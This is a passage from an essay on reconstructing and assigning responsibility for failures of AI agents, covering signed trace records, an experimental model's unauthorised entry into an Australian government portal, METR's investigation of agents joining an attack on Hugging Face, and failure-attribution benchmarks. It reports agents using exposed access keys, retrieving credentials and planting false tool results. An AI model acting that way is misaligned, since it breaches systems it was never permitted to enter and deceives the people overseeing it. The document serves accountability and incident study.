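The provider encrypts the trace, computes the hash of the encrypted file, and sends the pointer along with the agent's answer. The association needs only a few hundred bytes to store the pointer. If the tenant later complains, the association can ask for that exact record. The provider can't credibly claim that it never made one, and if it produces an edited version, the hash won't match.

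A valid pointer shows that the provider once had the file, but the provider may have deleted it since. An outsider can check whether the provider still has the file without reading the trace. When the provider creates the pointer, it divides the encrypted file into blocks, builds a Merkle tree from them, and uses the root as the pointer's hash. The outsider later requests some of the blocks at random and checks each one against the root. If a tenth of the blocks are missing, 29 random requests have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing the loss.

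The check is less likely to find a single damaged block. It also can't show whether the provider still has the key, without which the file is useless. The provider could leave a copy of the key with an independent lawyer or auditor. The encrypted file might also contain nonsense, which nobody would know until it was opened.

### How far this answers the objection of trade secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep traces private. A full trace can reveal the provider's instructions to the model, the sources it searches and the checks it runs, all of which may have taken years to develop. A customer could copy them or pass them to a competitor, and a court could later award damages but couldn't make them secret again. Traces may also contain other people's private information or describe an unpatched security hole. If the law forced companies to share everything they recorded, some would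 probably record less.

Signed pointers address the part of this objection about admitting that a record exists. Confirming that the provider kept a trace for one repair probably wouldn't give away its methods, although a competitor who collected enough pointers could estimate how busy the provider was.

A pointer to a file doesn't determine who may open it. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the file and answer a narrow question, such as whether the message to the contractor mentioned the oxygen machine. The tenant would get her answer without seeing the provider's instructions. But she would have to trust an auditor whom the provider might be paying and whose reading she couldn't check.

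An auditor can be more useful if customers keep pointers to a company's records. When the company supplies the list of records for an audit, it can leave out the awkward ones. If the auditor chooses from the customers' pointers instead, the company has to produce each chosen record or explain why it can't.

Companies also keep information secret even when it has little commercial value. A provider may be embarrassed that nobody tested its model on gas faults, but a competitor could hardly use that fact to build a product. A reasonable rule would be to give customers the known limits, versions and dates of changes routinely, and reserve the confidential procedure for prompts, code and full traces.

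### The Australian Medicare portal

Contracts and pointers can't help an organisation that doesn't know it is part of the chain. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions, one of many tasks in its internal training and evaluation. It lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and opened files that weren't public. Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's customer and had no reason to expect records from it.

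In its statement *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Further details come from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline. Dates here are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

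| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
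| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in Sydney was 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco. Records that may cross a border should include the time zone.

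#### Who held which record

OpenAI knew what task it had given the model and had records of the model's activity. Those records existed from June, but the company noticed the incident only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Services Australia had logs too, and by 18 September its staff were checking them against OpenAI's account. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

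Sometimes neither side could establish what had happened from its own records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of three other government sites, including the Victorian health department's, where agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI knew what the agents had done but said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's access policies.

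The agents fetched public statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through other companies' browsing and download services, so the institute's logs might point to those services instead of OpenAI. If every request had carried an identifier for the agent, as Chan proposed, the institute could have asked OpenAI for the matching trace. But the services would have had to pass the identifier on, and someone at the institute would still have needed a reason to look.

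#### An early statement that outlived its evidence

OpenAI wrote in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Eight days later, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this and described the incident as "low impact". The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that by the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved credentials.

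OpenAI may have learned more after its first statement, which was accurate if its review had found no such evidence by then. But once the agency had copied that statement into a briefing, a correction on OpenAI's website wouldn't change the copy. A company that sends a provisional finding should give it a date and version number, keep a list of recipients, and send each of them any correction. The agency should copy the date and source into its own documents so that a minister can see how old the finding is and who made it.

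#### Why the warning took so long

Most of the delay occurred at OpenAI. Of the 88 days between the access and the portal's closure, about 54 passed before the company documented the incident and another 29 before it sent the email. Services Australia took less than six days. The agency was slow to find the message, and its ordinary escalation added days, but it would be unfair to hold the two organisations equally responsible.

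Kwon explained the 29 days at the hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Neither reason seems malicious, but OpenAI could have sent the date and the name of the site while it investigated.

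An early warning also helps preserve evidence. Suppose an agency deletes its server logs after 60 days. Logs from 19 June would be deleted on 18 August, so a warning on 12 August would have come in time to save them, but one on 10 September would have been more than three weeks too late. The agency could have stopped the deletion before it knew everything that had happened.

Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify organisations even when it had only partial information. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. He said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is only one case and the company's own account.

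OpenAI was still searching its records back to November 2025 and had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It had about 50 petabytes of data to review and was spending more than US$500,000 a day using its models to help. No outside auditor could read that much material, so an audit would have to test the search, for example by planting known incidents in the data and counting how many the models found. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, but outsiders cannot confirm this from its answer alone.

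#### What followed the hearing

The government had already ordered a review of its arrangements on the day it disclosed the breach. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet covered what AI companies should have to report and share during an incident. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Some coverage, such as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), described immediate reporting as a coming obligation. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is worded more cautiously, saying that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

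The reporting deadline should run from when a company first has good reason to think that its system entered someone else's, with corrections to follow. If it runs from when the company understands the incident, the company can wait for weeks while it investigates. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies making timely reports can expect some protection from penalties. That would remove one reason to delay, provided the protection doesn't also excuse withholding the trace.

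The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders couldn't compare the two. The emails and messages that show the delays day by day became public about two weeks later, after Senator Fatima Payman requested them.

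## Reconstructing a failure and finding its cause

The emails and messages from the Australian inquiry show a delay day by day, but finding a cause also means working out what would have happened if one event had gone differently. An investigator can often do this by running experiments on a copy of the system, but only if someone has saved what is needed to run them.

Suppose the housing association discovers that the tenant with the oxygen machine was one of many. Since 1 March, half of the tenants who mentioned medical equipment when reporting an electrical fault have waited dangerously long for a visit, compared with 1 per cent before. Two changes took effect that day. The provider gave the repairs agent a new prompt, which told it to send the contractor a one-line summary instead of the tenant's full message. The association adopted new repair rules, which moved partial power loss from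 urgent to routine.

### Save the records before repairing the system

The association should first get an electrician to anyone still waiting. Before anyone repairs the system, the association should stop the automatic deletion of logs and copy the traces, the settings, and the old and new versions of the prompt and rules. It should ask the provider and the contractor to do the same that day, since their logs may expire sooner.

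A well-meant repair can prevent investigators from reconstructing the failure. An engineer who restores the old prompt helps the tenants, but if she overwrites the new one, nobody can test it. The copies kept for the investigation should also include successful cases for comparison, which people tend to forget.

### Put every event on one clock

Next, the investigator merges everyone's logs into one timeline, noting the source of each timestamp and how exact it is. The timeline should include changes to the system as well as events in the case.

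Differences between clocks can make an innocent party look guilty. Suppose the supervisor approved the visit at 09:20 and the booking agent confirmed it at 09:21, but the contractor's clock was eight minutes slow. The contractor's log would show the booking at 09:13, seven minutes before the approval. The investigator can catch this by checking a message that both companies logged. The association's log shows its request being sent at 09:05, but the contractor's log shows it arriving at 08:57, so at least one clock was wrong.

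The timeline should also start well before the first complaint, because the latest change may only have worsened an older fault, as a change at Anthropic did on 29 August 2025.

### Sort the cases by version and settings

The investigator then groups the cases by the version that handled them and counts both successes and failures. Here are invented figures for tenants who mentioned medical equipment.

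| Prompt | Rules | Requests | Dangerously late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 200 | 2 |
| New | New | 40 | 20 |
| New | Old | 0 | – |
| Old | New | 0 | – |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 50 per cent. But the changes were introduced together, so the table doesn't separate their effects. Introducing them a week apart would have filled one of the empty rows. Even then, something else might have changed in the same week. A storm, for example, would have kept electricians busy and made more visits late under any version.

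### Replay the cases and remove one change at a time

To fill the empty rows, the investigator replays saved requests on an isolated copy of the system. She starts with the version that failed, because if the failure doesn't recur there, she can learn little about its cause from experiments on that copy.

Changing the system before a replay adds a problem to the ordinary limits of replay. The saved tool results cover only the lookups the agent made at the time. With the old prompt, the agent might look up something else, and there would be no saved result to return. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) repeat replays on systems they don't fully control and report how closely each one follows the recorded actions. If a replay soon departs from the record, its result deserves less weight.

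Investigators commonly undo one change at a time and see whether the failure stops. This works if the harm needed both the new prompt and the new rules. With the old prompt, the contractor would have seen the words "oxygen machine" and could have asked for an emergency visit. The old rules would have made the visit urgent even without those words. Undoing either change therefore brings the risk back to 1 per cent.

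Now suppose the rules never changed, and the second change was a new booking form at the contractor with no space for medical notes. Either the short summary or the new form is enough to lose the warning. Undoing just one makes no difference, so an investigator who tries each in turn may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. She can avoid this by also starting from the old system and adding one change at a time.

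| Version tested | Risk if the harm needs both changes | Risk if either change is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1% | 1% |
| Only the short summary | 1% | 50% |
| Only the other change | 1% | 50% |
| Both changes | 50% | 50% |

If ten changes separate the old system from the new one, testing all 1,024 combinations is impractical. A sensible first pass is to test just 22 versions: the old system, the new system, the old system with each change added alone, and the new system with each change removed alone. This would miss a fault that either of two separate pairs of changes could cause.

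The number of replays needed depends on the size of the effect. The formula used earlier for graded answers gives roughly ten runs of each version to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 50 per cent risk, but about 2,300 to distinguish 1 per cent from 2 per cent.

People are harder to test. The supervisor who approved the visit now knows how the case ended, so asking her to decide again would prove little. The investigator could instead show the same screen to other supervisors, mixed in with ordinary approvals, and count how many of them question it.

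### From a cause to a share of the harm

Once the experiments are done, someone will ask how much each party contributed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, express a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

κ(p) = Pr(harm) − Pr(harm without p's part)

The phrase "without p's part" is ambiguous. Removing the provider could mean having no repairs agent at all, or having the same agent with its old prompt. Hu and colleagues prefer the second comparison, which keeps the party's role and removes only the decisions in question. They also accept that nobody can observe κ directly, so investigators have to estimate it from traces, replays and controlled removals.

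Under this definition, the parties' scores in the oxygen example can add up to more or less than the actual rise in risk. If the risk rises from 1 to 50 per cent only when both changes are made, removing either one lowers it by 49 percentage points. Each party therefore scores 49, and the scores add up to 98, twice the actual rise. If either change alone is enough to raise the risk to 50 per cent, removing just one doesn't lower it, so each party scores zero even though the risk rose by 49 points.

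Hu and colleagues convert the scores into shares of responsibility, in proportion to κ and only for parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They assign the rest to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring. Scaling removes the double counting, but a score of zero stays zero, so the provider and the contractor would both get no share, even if each had made a foreseeable mistake. Thompson's test would count both as causes, because it sets aside any other sufficient act.

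#### Averaging over the order of events

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both results. It adds the changes one at a time, measures how much each one raises the risk, and averages each change's effect over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Both needed: summary, other change | Either enough: summary, other change |
|---|---|---|
| Summary first | 0, 49 | 49, 0 |
| Other change first | 49, 0 | 0, 49 |
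| Average | 24.5, 24.5 | 24.5, 24.5 |

The shares now add up to the actual increase of 49 points. Equal shares also seem reasonable if we know only the effect of each change, because swapping the two changes leaves every result the same.

But the shares are the same whether the harm requires both changes or either change alone causes it. If it requires both, reversing the easier one prevents the harm, but if either alone causes it, both companies have to act. Readers can't tell which case applies from the figure of 24.5 alone, so the four test results should accompany it.

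The shares also depend on how the investigator divides events. Suppose the association's rule change is logged as two entries, and the harm requires both entries and the new prompt. Averaging over three entries gives 16.3 points to each, so the association's total rises from 24.5 to 32.7, although it did nothing more.

Equal effects don't imply equal blame, either. The contractor might have announced its new form a month ahead, while the provider told nobody about the new prompt. Shapley shares are a fair summary of what the experiments found, but I don't think a court or an insurer should divide fault by them alone.

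### How well software finds the faulty step

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a program can identify from the log of a failed task which agent was responsible and at which step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 of the benchmark's 184 logs come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled, and 58 come from a system that people designed. Human experts agreed on the correct answers over several rounds.

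Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act many times in one log. The best of the original methods, which used a language model to judge the log, identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

Results have improved since. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent turns the log into a graph, with an arrow wherever a later action reused something faulty from an earlier one. Another agent starts at a suspect action and works backwards, moving the blame to an earlier action only if the original log confirms that the error came from there.

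| Method | Algorithm-assembled teams: agent, step | Human-designed system: agent, step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 reading the whole log | 67.2%, 46.4% | 50.0%, 22.4% |
| CHIEF, from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8%, 45.6% | 72.4%, 29.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 71.2%, 55.2% | 63.8%, 29.3% |

The highest step score is 55.2 per cent, or 69 correct answers out of 125. The previous record was 65 out of 126, so the lead is only a few logs. On the human-designed system, the best methods still found the right step in only 17 of 58 cases.

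In the same study, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, raised the score of an older model, Sonnet 4, from 20.6 to 48.4 per cent on the first set of logs. The newer Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points. For record-keepers, a clear layout takes almost no effort and can help a weaker model a great deal.

Researchers sometimes also count answers that are close to the correct step. Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of it in 84 per cent of the algorithm-assembled cases. That would help someone searching a log of several hundred steps, but in the nine-step oxygen trace, any answer from step 2 to step 8 would count as close to step 5.

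#### One right answer per log

The benchmark accepts only one agent and one step as the answer for each failure, so it suits an isolated mistake better than a failure spread across several agents or steps. In the oxygen case, the expected answer would probably be the repairs agent's summary. The result would omit the empty medical field, the new rules and the supervisor's bare screen. According to Du and Chen, in 58.7 per cent of the Who&When logs, an agent whose job was to check or coordinate stayed silent through the decisive error, and the benchmark did not name that agent.

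Experts may also disagree for good reasons about which step caused a failure, because people who assume different correct ways of doing the task will point to different steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that keeps their different judgements. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can guess the labelled step from its position, and so reports how far a method beats guesses based on position alone.

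Progress is faster when only one agent is involved. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls the single-agent part of Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, nearly saturated, and tests only on the benchmark's 1,750 text logs from teams of agents. An investigator of a diffuse failure can reasonably use these programs to choose where to start reading, but shouldn't treat the agent they identify as the culprit.

### Audita: grading several causes at once

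Du and Chen designed Audita to handle shared causes. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and the record goes into a Merkle tree. When something goes wrong, the program discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then searches for the smallest sets of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm, sometimes holding other facts fixed, and tests each set by replay. An action's grade is:

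grade = 1 ÷ (actions in the set + facts held fixed)

If the harm in the oxygen case were certain instead of 50 per cent likely and needed both changes, removing one would prevent it, so each change would get a grade of 1. If instead either change were sufficient, an investigator would have to remove both to prevent the harm, so each would get ½. The grades distinguish these two situations, which Shapley averaging treats the same, but they aren't shares and don't have to add up to 1.

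Audita reports separately whether each party had a duty, whether it broke that duty, and whether the breach affected the outcome. A party can therefore be a cause of the failure without being at fault, or break a rule without affecting the outcome.

#### What the tests found

Du and Chen ran three sets of 480 cases in which three AI agents worked on each school maths problem and a fourth combined their answers. The researchers planted faults, then measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, with zero as a perfect score.

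| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model naming one culprit | 0.589 |
| Shapley averaging | 0.223 |
| Audita, without the correct maths answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, the agent that combined the answers shared responsibility with an agent that had made a mistake, because the combining agent had a duty to stop such mistakes. A method that names only one responsible agent would be incomplete almost every time. On the smallest model tested, however, Shapley averaging had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

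They also built more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents, with causal patterns drawn from 42 public accident records. Audita's error was zero in every pattern, but the simulation's correct answers rest on the same theory of causation as the program. The result therefore shows that the program calculates what its designers intended. It doesn't show whether a court or an engineer would accept their theory.

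The results for accidents with no culprit are more persuasive. In 300 such accidents, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". A chatbot asked whose fault something was may therefore name someone even when nobody was at fault.

#### Where it stops working

Audita can only assess parties against written duties. When Du and Chen changed the list of duties but not the facts, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. In any real dispute, the parties would argue mainly about the list.

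It also needs a system that investigators can rerun and a record of all the important communication. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the record, the program missed part of the responsibility, though it didn't assign any wrongly. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 51.1 per cent for the best simple method using the same model.

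The calculation takes about a second for eight possible causes, and the time doubles with each additional cause. At that rate, 20 causes would take over an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks, so investigators would still have to narrow the list themselves. Du and Chen acknowledge that all the evidence so far comes from simulations and test problems.

### Warnings while an agent is still running

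Hu and colleagues tested whether software could detect problems before a task failed. They converted agents' logs into a standard form and trained several monitors to read each run as it happened and predict whether it would fail within a fixed number of steps. The tests covered web browsing, customer service, specialised skills and work in a computer terminal.

All the trained monitors beat random guessing on all four benchmarks. One version sorts behaviour into a few states that a person can read. On the web tasks, it gave a risk of 0.518 to an agent that kept clicking without typing, and 0.038 to one whose search suited its task.

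The trial doesn't show that causal contribution can be estimated during a run, though Hu and colleagues present it as preliminary evidence that it can. Repeated clicking may be a symptom of a broken website, and a monitor can predict failure from it without identifying who broke the site. To estimate κ, they would have had to remove one party's contribution and see whether the risk fell. Instead, they assign warning signs to a skill developer or a platform operator by interpretation. The monitors are still worth developing because they would be useful for stopping a run or saving extra records from it.

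### Six days inside OpenAI

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a rare public example of outsiders investigating a failure on this scale. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let in two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned one visit but made three, totalling six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

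| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then 200 more | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | These covered a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Nearly all the relevant agents were included |

The early transcripts came from a search for known signs of the intrusion, so they were likely to favour what OpenAI already knew about. They accounted for only about 30 per cent of the messages about the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the period that mentioned the agents' main message board.

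METR checked the larger set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Any investigator who receives records from a company can run the same test if she has a second source to sample from.

#### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for places where an agent had happened to see the current time, then estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes.

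The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate, and METR warns that estimates elsewhere may be off by hours. Recording a timestamp with every action would have made this estimation unnecessary.

#### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to check.

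Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. An early search for deception also missed the false tool results that agents had planted in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found these on their last visit, and all those they found were obvious, small-scale tests.

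GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but doubts that it would have detected any. A model from another company would have been a better choice, at least for a second reading of the most important transcripts. People should also read a random sample, because the passages an AI analyst selects won't include what it overlooked.

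#### What they could not test

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't replay the events with one factor removed. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and OpenAI's planned repairs. The investigators could therefore report much more about what happened than about what caused it.

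OpenAI also chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment, but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. That admission matters, though it would be unfair to dismiss the report because of it. OpenAI extended METR's access twice, and each extension exposed weaknesses in the earlier drafts.

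METR asks for more access than it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR also wants researchers to test whether removing parts of the training data changes the behaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. A company should therefore keep a secure, runnable copy of any model it withdraws after an incident.

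### A timed drill before anything goes wrong

Hu and colleagues say that deploying an agent responsibly requires, among other things, practicing incident plans with human participants. They report no evidence on how much this practice helps. Still, running a drill is less disruptive than discovering during a real emergency that nobody can open the logs.

The housing association could expand the retention check, in which someone finds the record of one decision from five months ago, into a full drill. Two people who didn't build the system would take a randomly chosen decision through the whole procedure, with help from the provider and the contractor. A possible scoring sheet follows, with two points for each task and time limits that are only a starting point.

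| Task | Time limit | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Save the records | 2 hours | Every company confirms that it has stopped deletion |
| Build the timeline | 1 day | Each time has a source, and the companies' clocks agree after correction |
| Identify the version | 2 hours | The saved model, prompt and rules match their recorded hashes |
| Replay the decision | 1 day | It runs in isolation, and the team reports how often the result recurs |
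| Remove one change | 2 days | The team measures the effect and states how uncertain it is |

The team should get one point if it finishes late or has to ask the engineers who built the system. It should get none if a record is missing, and the association should then fix that gap before the next drill.

Reconstructing an ordinary past decision tests the records better than it tests the investigators, because nobody knows the right answer. In a later drill, an organiser could plant two changes in a copy of the system, each enough on its own to cause the failure, and see whether the team finds both. Another drill could use a bad outcome that no change caused, with full marks only if the team reports that it found no culprit.

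## Deciding who must answer when the record shows no culprit

A drill can end with a correct finding of "no culprit", but after a real injury someone still has to explain what happened, pay for the harm and prevent a repeat. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible in such a case. Courts and legislatures can't wait for them to agree, so they have found several ways to make someone answer for the harm without first proving who was to blame.

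### A case in which everyone did their job

The hardest cases are those in which everyone met their duties. Suppose this were true of the oxygen case. The harm would not have happened without both changes of 1 March. The provider's new prompt cut each tenant's message to one line, and the association's new rules made partial power loss routine.

| Party | What it did |
|---|---|
| Provider | Tested one-line summaries on 5,000 old requests under the old rules; no visit came dangerously late |
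| Association | Had an electrician review the new rules while the contractor still received full messages |
| Contractor | Met the deadline it received |
| Supervisor | Checked everything on her screen |

The tenant's spare oxygen cylinder runs out on Wednesday night, and she wakes up in hospital. Assume that neither the law nor good practice required anyone to do more, and that nobody in these roles could reasonably have foreseen how the two changes would combine.

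### The argument over responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer can't foresee. The manufacturer then lacks the control that would make blame fair, so society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

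This fits one step of the oxygen case. No one at the provider told the model to leave out the oxygen machine, and no one could have predicted which words it would drop from that message. But people wrote the three-day rule and designed the supervisor's screen. A human dispatcher who took one-line notes could have lost the same words, with the same harm to the tenant. Most of the puzzle comes from how the organisations divided the work, a problem much older than machine learning.

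Matthias's argument also depends on how precisely someone has to foresee a mistake. Anyone who shortens thousands of messages can expect some summaries to omit something important. By Thompson's standard, foreseeing that kind of mistake is enough to make a person responsible for guarding against it. The provider's best defence is that it expected omissions, tested for them and found them harmless under the rules of the time.

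In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that people were using one term for four different gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | In the oxygen case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | Nobody deserves blame |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the outcome to those affected | The association can, if the trace is complete |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the decision to citizens | The same trace helps, if a public body asks for it |
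| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | Nobody had the job of checking the two changes together |

Records are most useful against the two accountability gaps. They can't identify a blameworthy person where none exists, or give someone a duty after the time when it was needed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement, including the people, so that it responds to the reasons that matter and at least one person understands it well enough to answer for it. In the oxygen case, that person would have needed to know about both the prompt and the rules.

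Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also from 2021, he describes moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can cope with new kinds of technology. On this view, the tenant can demand an explanation and a change of procedure without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. That is a sensible description of what she might do next, but it is less convincing as a complete answer, because the provider, the association and the contractor can each truthfully reply that they did their part.

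In 2022, by contrast, Peter Königs asked those who worry about responsibility gaps to say when they occur and why they are bad. When a healthy tree falls on a car in a storm, nobody thinks the lack of a culprit is a moral problem. Nobody deserves blame in the oxygen case either, but several organisations set up the arrangement and saved money by it, while the tenant had no say and was injured. That is a good reason to make the organisations share the cost, even if none of them did anything wrong.

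If nobody deserves blame, nobody has escaped it, so the unfilled duty is a more serious problem than the missing culprit. Reed and colleagues propose allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the business that uses the system remaining primarily responsible. The last criterion is useful here because the association, as the only party dealing with both the provider and the contractor, was best placed to arrange a joint test before the next change.

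### Who receives the remainder

Hu and colleagues try to divide responsibility by rule, using each party's causal contribution, κ, and what it could have foreseen. They judge foresight by what a reasonably informed person in that role should have expected, so that a company can't escape by neglecting its own safety tests. In simplified form:

share = c × κ if the harm was foreseeable, otherwise 0

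remainder = 1 − the sum of the shares

The remainder goes to the "institutional layer". Any party that contributed to a foreseeable harm must receive a share above zero, however complex the system was.

The rule leaves only the constant c unspecified. Suppose that, unlike in the hard case, the provider and the association could both have foreseen the harm, and each has a κ of 0.49.

| Value of c | Provider | Association | Institutions |
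|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 51% |

Both rows satisfy the rule that everything must add up to 100 per cent, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left, so we can't use it to choose between them. An institution could therefore owe almost nothing or more than half, depending on a choice that Hu and colleagues don't explain how to make.

When nobody could have foreseen the harm, every share is zero and institutions receive the whole amount. But Hu and colleagues hold that an institution bears the remainder only if it had the authority and capacity to close the gap, or to absorb its cost, and failed to do so. If no institution meets that condition, the calculation still allocates 100 per cent to institutions, but none of them has to bear it.

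Here are the likeliest candidates.

| Institution | Could it pay the tenant? | Could it prevent a repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Probably not; it has no fund for victims | Yes, by requiring joint tests, though new standards take years |
| Housing regulator | Not usually | It could give the association orders, but might have no power over the provider |
| Liability insurer | Only if the company it insures is legally liable | Indirectly, through its premiums and conditions |
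| Compensation fund | Yes, if one exists and covers her injury | Not without powers over the companies |

None of them clearly does both. The insurer would not pay under an ordinary negligence rule, because liability insurance pays only when someone is liable, and here nobody is. In their worked example of an agent browsing the web, Hu and colleagues name a skill developer, a platform operator and an agent developer, but not the institution that receives the remainder.

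A remainder is therefore useful only if someone has agreed to receive it before the harm occurs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly arranges this within individual companies. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's department for digital policy, explains that providers must allocate four jobs: overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people in these jobs adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles Thompson's proposal for overseers but adds resources. However, the code covers each company separately, and the oxygen case needed an overseer responsible for watching two companies.

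### The patient who woke up with a paralysed arm

Courts dealt with silent groups of defendants long before AI. In 1939 Joseph Ybarra went into a California hospital to have his appendix removed. The anaesthetist laid him back against two hard objects near the top of his shoulders, and he lost consciousness. He woke the next morning with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and the muscles around it later became paralysed and wasted away. He sued the doctors and nurses who had looked after him but could not say which of them had hurt him, or how, and the trial court dismissed his case.

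The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1944. Chief Justice Gibson, in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, relied on a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. It has three conditions:

- the accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen unless someone was negligent;
- something under the defendant's exclusive control caused it;
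- the injured person did not contribute to it.

The defendants said that Ybarra couldn't meet the second condition because he had passed through several people's hands. Gibson replied that each defendant, or their staff, had controlled his body or the equipment at some point. An unconscious patient can't be expected to identify the negligent person, so the court placed the "burden of initial explanation" on the defendants, who could explain what they had done.

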